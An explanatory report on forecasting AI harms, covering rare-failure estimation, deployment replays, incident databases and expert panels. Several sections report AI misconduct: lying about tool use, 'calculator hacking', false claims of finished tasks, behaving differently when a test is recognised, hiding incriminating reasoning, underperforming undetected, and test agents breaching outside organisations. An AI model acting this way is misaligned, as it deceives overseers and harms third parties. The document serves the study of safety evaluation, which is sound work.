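Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these, forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and checked the forecast on four Anthropic models. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries affected the forecast as much as extreme ones.

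The extreme-value forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, so no single forecast is very reliable. The extreme-value method did err less often on the dangerous side, underestimating the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

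The extreme-value method beat the baseline by much more when the researchers forecast how many queries would cross a danger threshold that almost no test queries had crossed. It was off by a factor of six or seven, while the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of the harmful information. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When the worst query went from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing three times out of four.

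The method also worked without hostile users. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical advice, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act.

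The study's forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as its tests. Within that range, error grew slowly as the forecasts extended further. For the chance of at least one harmful reply, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries and 23 at 500,000. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, and forecasting at that scale would mean extending the trend twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold, but checking would take a test set of billions of queries.

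### Measuring very small probabilities

The first step of the method is expensive, because measuring a one-in-ten-million chance by repeated sampling takes tens of millions of replies. Several papers from 2026 reduce the cost with importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that misbehaves much more often. They sample replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful one this weight:

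w = P(reply from the real model) / P(reply from the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the real model writes it once in ten million, each copy of that reply sampled from the unsafe version counts as one millionth of a failure. The average count over all the unsafe version's samples is an estimate of the real model's failure rate. The estimate will be too low if the real model can fail in ways that the unsafe version hardly ever does.

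*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies a similar technique to even rarer events. Its rationale is that a one-in-a-billion failure still matters if a billion people run AI agents continuously. Both papers estimate the failure rate for a given query, so to forecast failures in use, a developer still needs to know which queries people will send.

Researchers also need a suitable way to score such estimates. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of one in a million from one in a thousand, because both are close to zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues for a score that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. Auditors can miss a real failure if the estimate is too low and waste time if it is too high.

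### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries resemble real ones. OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by running new models on recorded conversations. Its researchers wrote about these "production evaluations" in December 2025. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

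The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

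OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. A forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
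|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the large changes in the first two rows. In the other three, the forecast rate was lower than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was higher. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

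OpenAI had a set of hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with these prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. Thirteen of the rates of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the results gave no direction of change.

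A much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was about as accurate as the replay on average over the 20 categories. The replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably regard large changes as most important. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and a method that sometimes predicts changes that don't happen will cause false alarms.

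The published figures use forecasts registered on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. The first set did not significantly beat the previous model's rates either.

Most of the large errors came from the simulation, which ran the model through different software from the live product. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but often did not. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software difference, so its later forecasts may be better.

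Replays can also uncover misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how many new problems a search would miss.

The replay cannot measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Importance sampling may eventually allow replays to measure these rarer failures. For now, the replay works best for common misbehaviour and the extreme-value method for rare failures.

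Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest.

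### New users, new tools and attackers

Forecasts from both methods hold only if people use the new model much as they used the old one. Usage changes with the seasons, world events and new features. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which helps with gradual change but not if people bring new kinds of work to a model because it is more capable.

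New tools and greater autonomy are harder to account for. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. At first, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

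The imitation is least reliable when a new model does something the old one never tried, because the original conversation then offers little guidance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on the work OpenAI's staff already gave to agents, but weaker evidence about the longer and less supervised tasks that people may give Astra because it is better.

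OpenAI encountered this problem with a model that worked on tasks for long periods. In July 2026, it described incidents that had led it to pause the model's internal use. It concluded that tests should match real runs in kind and length, and turned the incidents into new tests. Improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

After the 2026 breaches by AI agents being tested, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Zero failures in a test, however, only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. On a test of 300 tasks, for example, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish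 reliability.

Attackers deliberately change the distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues drew all their queries from one fixed source, whereas a real attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. OpenAI now has automated attackers that adapt this way, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts.

Scoring all the attempts together matters because a persistent attacker can be almost certain to succeed eventually even if each attempt rarely works. Prompt injection attacks hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks that fail rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have fallen from 98% to 19%. With 500 attempts, the chance for Astra would be 65%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts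 would probably do better.

### When a model recognises the test

More test queries do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.01% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.02%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.95%, nearly 50 times higher. An extreme-value forecast based on such tests would also be too low, because it would extrapolate from probabilities that are too low.

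Models could realistically recognize tests on this scale. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability.

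A model that can identify a test when asked may still not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of runs in a set of scheming tests (scheming is covert action against the developer's wishes). Nearly all of that 26.8% came from one of the fifteen tests, where the share was 44%. The share was 4% or less in thirteen of the others. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, was 62% for the scheming tests, 76% for tests of cheating and 0.12% for real conversations.

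*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Models recognise some tests more often than others, so the effect on measured failure rates probably varies too. Replaying conversations largely avoids this problem for ordinary chat, since GPT-5.2 rated replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often. It doesn't solve the problem for dangerous situations that have never come up in real use, because researchers have to invent those, and models can more easily recognise invented situations as tests.

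Researchers may also find it harder to measure how often newer models recognise tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. If a model mentions tests less often, it may therefore be recognising fewer of them or writing about them less.

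The graders that count misbehaviour also read this reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll tested how much the graders depend on it by hiding it from them in the WildChat replays. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

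## What incident records can say about future rates of harm

Once people are using an AI system, forecasters can count the harm it does instead of inferring it from tests. Car insurers divide past accidents by the number of cars on the road and assume next year's rate will be similar. Researchers who count AI incidents rarely know what number to divide by, and AI changes so fast that past rates may not hold.

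### Three records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the case to be included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. The editors' checks make the records fairly reliable, but the records over-represent conspicuous cases and those covered by English-language media.

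The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, automated record, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software collects news stories about AI, and language models sort the events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event counts as an incident if an AI system contributed to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD also records "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to such harm. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. By early December 2026, the monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

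The OECD counts even warnings about AI as hazards. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings, including one from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. The number of entries therefore grows when people worry more about AI, whether or not AI does more damage.

The third record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes spot-checks of the results but no systematic validation so far. Because the tracker adds no incidents of its own, a rise in both it and the database is only one piece of evidence.

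The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is more useful for seeing which harms are growing. Booth (2026) used it in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* to show that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Applying the overall growth rate to each kind of harm would have given bad forecasts for all three. In the tracker, 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, so it holds far more evidence about these than about other kinds of malicious use.

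### Why the count goes up

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

N = U × r × q

The number of incidents in a database, N, is the product of the amount of use (U), the number of harmful events per unit of use (r), and the share of those events that are recorded (q). A forecaster mainly wants to know r and U, but the databases provide only N. In the AI Incident Database, N rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming q stayed the same, r fell by about 22% if use doubled, but rose by about 29% if use grew by only 20%. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise in N partly reflects closer media attention, which would mean that q rose too.

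Editors' choices also change q. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new records for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January. During the later period he noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of that period's 25 new records of political influence concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

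Many records also arrive late. Of the first 122 in that batch, 37 concern events from 2025, enough to raise that year's count by about a tenth. The count for the latest year in any chart is therefore too low, and a forecaster who fits a trend to it will underestimate growth.

The OECD's series also has a break in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its older sorting software with language models. It has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The software follows each story for four days, so later articles about the same event are likely to become a new entry. This may be why the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic agreed to in 2025 has an entry dated December 2026. The OECD says in one place that the monitor adds an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it adds around 30.

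To estimate r, researchers would need a measure of use and a way to find nearly all the harm. Robotaxis come closest to meeting both requirements, since operators know how many miles their cars drive and a collision is hard to hide. Chatbot developers can count conversations but often don't learn what a user did next. For scams, investigators may not know which system's use to count, and Booth reports that over a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

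The OECD divides its count of incidents and hazards by the number of all news events about AI, and finds that this share has fallen. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise compares themes such as child safety and cyberattacks by their share of coverage. Using shares corrects for the growing amount of AI news. But more articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share of incidents and hazards, even if AI caused as much harm as before.

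A survey gets nearer to a true rate because it doesn't depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations about their own AI incidents, and 8% reported at least one in 2024 and 8% again in 2025. Affected organisations had incidents more often, with the share reporting three to five rising from 30% to 50%. These rates are still per organisation, so a firm that used AI ten times as much in 2025 as in 2024 counts only once each year.

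### When nothing has happened yet

Incident records may contain no cases of the worst harms. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study of AI-enabled terrorism at Harvard's Belfer Center, defines a major event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that no major biological or chemical incident had occurred yet.

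A record with no incidents still sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, as a safety test with no failures does. After n years without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is roughly 3/n, so fifty such years are consistent with a rate as high as 6% a year.

Chatbots have been widely available only since the end of 2022. Four years without an event give an upper bound of 0.75 events a year, or about a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, so the record has added almost nothing to what people already thought.

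Counting incidents is also too slow to detect a large change in a small risk. Suppose that AI raises the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, as experts in one survey estimated. Even at the higher rate, an epidemic would happen only about once every 67 years on average. The chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after ten years without an epidemic. At least one epidemic in that decade would raise it to about 83%, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the epidemic.

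All these figures assume a constant rate. If the rate has been growing, early years without an event are weak evidence about the current rate, because an event was unlikely then even if the rate is high now. The table shows the 95% upper bound on this year's rate, in events per year, under three assumptions about growth.

| Quiet years so far | Constant rate | Rate grows 10% a year | Rate doubles every year |
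|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.27 | 1.5 |

If the rate of incidents is constant, 200 years without one lower the upper bound on the annual rate to 1.5%. If the rate grows by only 10% a year, the bound on the current rate never falls below about 27%, however long the record without incidents. If the rate doubles every year, the entire record provides only as much evidence as two years at today's rate.

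Casper bases his argument on how AI capabilities spread, not on the empty record. He argues that dangerous capabilities have so far always spread, and concludes that "something's eventually going to happen", with credible risks within months or a year or two. He also mentions the Red Four attack in India, in which people consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. His argument gives no rate of harm, so it can't replace the missing count, but it gives a reason to doubt that the coming years will be as quiet as past ones.

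### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, a kind of event that had rarely appeared in the records became common within months. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

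On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. By October, according to the Harvard Gazette, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia.

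The Anthropic cases give the strongest reason to doubt inferences from years with few reported incidents. The public record contained nothing about them at the end of June, although the tests had begun in April. If disclosure can take three months, a lack of reports from the latest three months shouldn't count as evidence that few incidents occurred. The databases add a further delay. Atherton notes that several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off for his August roundup.

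The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident, one victim or 700 misbehaving agents, so the rate depends heavily on the unit. The Meta and Google cases make it harder to blame one company's carelessness, which gives forecasters grounds to estimate a rate for the whole industry. That estimate would still be unreliable, because the usual formulas for counts assume that events are independent, and several breaches may share a cause, such as a common mistake in setting up tests. If developers fix the mistake, the rate could fall as abruptly as it rose.

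A forecaster working from past incidents would have had little warning of these breaches, because they came from tests and only 2% of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker happened before a system's release. One published prediction came fairly close, though at best it was right only about the kind of harm. In January 2026 Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told Booth that he expected many more cyberattacks with significant total losses "in the very near future". He gave no probability or date and did not mention agents escaping from tests. He was also speaking after Anthropic had intercepted an attack that used its coding assistant.

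Near misses can help estimate the rate of disasters. The estimate is the yearly number of near misses multiplied by the chance that one turns into a disaster, so four near misses a year with a 1% chance each give about a 4% chance of disaster a year. Incident records can supply the first number, but someone has to judge the second. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* reports that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the incident METR investigated felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That describes how many of the steps she thought had happened, and the remaining steps could be much harder. She also doubted that a later warning would be as clear, since future agents might cover their tracks. In that case, a smaller share of incidents would be recorded as the danger grew, and the count could fall while the true rate rose.

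### Deciding whether AI was to blame

OpenAI and Anthropic could identify their own agents because they had records of what the agents did. Victims of a criminal attack usually have no such records. In the OECD's entry for an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the summary calls the attack "AI-assisted", but the explanation below it says only that the attackers "likely" used AI tools. A language model wrote both texts from news articles. Another entry, from 1 December 2026, describes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations and compromised 125,000 documents, but does not specify what the AI contributed.

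Jackson and colleagues point out that the public lists of software vulnerabilities, though better technical sources, generally omit AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to check a risk model against past losses.

Even if incident records reliably labelled attacks as "AI-assisted", they would not show how many attacks AI caused. Suppose criminals carried out 1,000 attacks in a year before they had AI, and 1,100 in a later year, 900 of them with AI help. An incident database would show 900 AI-assisted attacks, but the total grew by only 100, and some of those might have happened anyway. If better defences would otherwise have cut attacks to 700, however, AI accounts for 400.

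To separate these cases, analysts need to know how many attacks there would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI help to become ever harder to identify as AI enters ordinary work. They conclude that the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit participants and compare those with AI help to those without it.

Lawsuits can also inflate incident counts. On 12 November 2026, advocacy groups sued five AI companies to stop them from developing new models, citing documented cyberattacks. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the lawsuit, so anyone who adds up its entries may count the same attacks twice.

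### Putting a price on losses with little history

An insurer that covers AI losses has to set a price despite these gaps. Actuaries have a standard way of using a short record, called credibility weighting, which blends it with the longer record of a similar risk:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × similar record, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of the insurer's own data, and k is the number of years at which the two records get equal weight. With two years of AI claims and a k of eight, Z is 0.2, so the similar record gets four-fifths of the weight in the price. For AI-assisted break-ins, the similar record might be claims on ordinary cyber insurance. The blend works well if AI attacks resemble the older ones in frequency and cost, but the insurer doesn't know whether they do.

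Analysts can also estimate expected losses from their component parts. Jackson and colleagues call Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk as an actuary would. Using FAIR, an analyst estimates how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much each success will cost. If a firm expects 20 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and a cost of $400,000 per success, its expected loss is $400,000 a year. In practice, the analyst enters a range for each part and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

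FAIR lets an analyst raise one part of the estimate, such as the number of attempts, without waiting for claims. Jackson and colleagues object that it was designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits. It does not account for AI systems that attack on their own, or for a sudden improvement in what attackers can do. An analyst can enter higher numbers by hand, but the result then depends on a forecast of AI capabilities instead of the history of losses.

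Insurers also rely on their customers' losses not all happening at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If they all run the same AI model and a single flaw causes all their losses together, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces $1 billion in claims about one year in 100 and none in the other years. After five years without a claim, it could easily conclude that this second group was very safe.

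## What expert panels say about AI risk, and what their numbers rest on

When there are no past losses to count, forecasters can ask experts for estimates. Most experts will give a number when asked, so the hard part is judging how reliable it is. That depends on who answers, how the question is worded, and how the organisers combine the answers.

Jackson and colleagues discuss three kinds of respondent. Specialists give the most valid estimates but are scarce. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, might partly replace them. Some researchers also use language models to simulate experts. Researchers have not yet worked out how to check the models' estimates against real outcomes, and matching the human experts would prove little, because groups of human experts disagree with one another.

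### Estimating in rounds

A meeting is a poor way to collect estimates, since junior people tend to agree with senior ones. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert makes an estimate and writes down the reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts estimate again. Most studies run two or more rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963.

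Organisers of expert panels collect reasons as well as estimates, because the same set of estimates can call for different revisions. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost a country's banks more than $1 billion next year. Four say about 10% and one says 60%. Her written explanation shows that she included the banks' spending on extra security staff, which the question leaves out, so she lowers her estimate to 15% in the next round. If she had written instead that the largest bank had just switched off its voice checks, the other four should have raised their estimates.

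The method can't remove an error that all the experts share. If all five have read the same mistaken report, a second round will only make them more confident in it. Agreement can also grow because people who disagree drop out.

Researchers also use Delphi-style estimates for single steps inside larger causal models, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

### 272 experts and 24 risks

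*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, so the panel answered before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the analysis.

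Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. They also approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. They could track replies only for the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and received 163 completed surveys. The researchers acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. That would push the estimates up.

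Participants estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so 163 people could rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 could rate environmental harm. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but someone who has spent a career on one danger may rate it higher than others would. Answers to another question hint at a difference between specialists and the full panel. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came only twentieth when specialists rated severity.

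For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late 2030. They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. The survey form also filled in each person's previous answers, which saved work but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

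Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. The table gives the averages for six of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
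| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

These figures are means, which a few high answers can raise substantially. If eight experts in ten say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, although most of the group thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks without precedent, such as AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers did not test these answers for consensus.

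The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Recruiting ten times as many experts would narrow it without correcting a mistake they share. The interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, extends below the 10% line, so the count of 18 risks above that line is also uncertain.

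The drop between the two futures is also hard to interpret. The estimate for catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, while the estimate for power centralisation fell only from 18% to 11%. One panelist explained that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes can't easily change. But risks that started high had more room to fall, and the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have had mandatory testing in mind and another a voluntary code.

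The panel agreed more readily on who is exposed and who should act. It rated users and the general public as most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts' disagreements about responsibility were mostly about values, so better data would not settle them.

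### What counts as a catastrophe

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it reached the top level on a scale covering ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses above $100 billion or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI either acquiring dangerous weapons skills or doing harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The study doesn't support that claim, because an expert who thought cyberattacks might cause $150 billion in losses and kill nobody would also have assigned points to the top level.

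The money threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. The researchers raised it from $10 billion after pilot testers objected that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One expert wrote that losses from discriminatory AI would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year even with mitigations. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so whether it meets the new threshold depends on whether an expert added up the years. The change also left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits no category.

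Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave far lower probabilities for AI disasters by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the question in at least one tournament was about the deaths of 800 million people. The choice of respondents may also contribute. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

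Readers might be tempted to combine the 24 figures into one overall probability. Simply adding 18 probabilities of at least 10% gives at least 180%, which is impossible. Treating the 18 risks as independent gives:

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Treating the risks as independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but they aren't independent, and some would be the same event under two names. A terrorist attack with a pathogen designed by AI fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Competition between developers, another of the 24, is harmful mainly because it leads them to release unsafe systems, which would then cause one of the other harms. If every catastrophe on the list were the same one, the overall figure would be about 22%, the highest single estimate. Nobody asked the experts for an overall figure, so the study doesn't show where between 22% and near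 certainty it lies. In their press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures, for the same reasons.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

A panel can also estimate how a risk would change if a specified event occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert put the chance at 0.3%.

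The participants then answered again under 13 assumptions about what language models would be able to do by early 2026. One was that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%. Some of the other assumptions raised it by a similar amount.

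The institute also asked the experts how much safeguards might reduce the risk. It first had them assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and their median estimate was 1.25%, compared with 1.5% for the virology question. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they also assumed that developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and that the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

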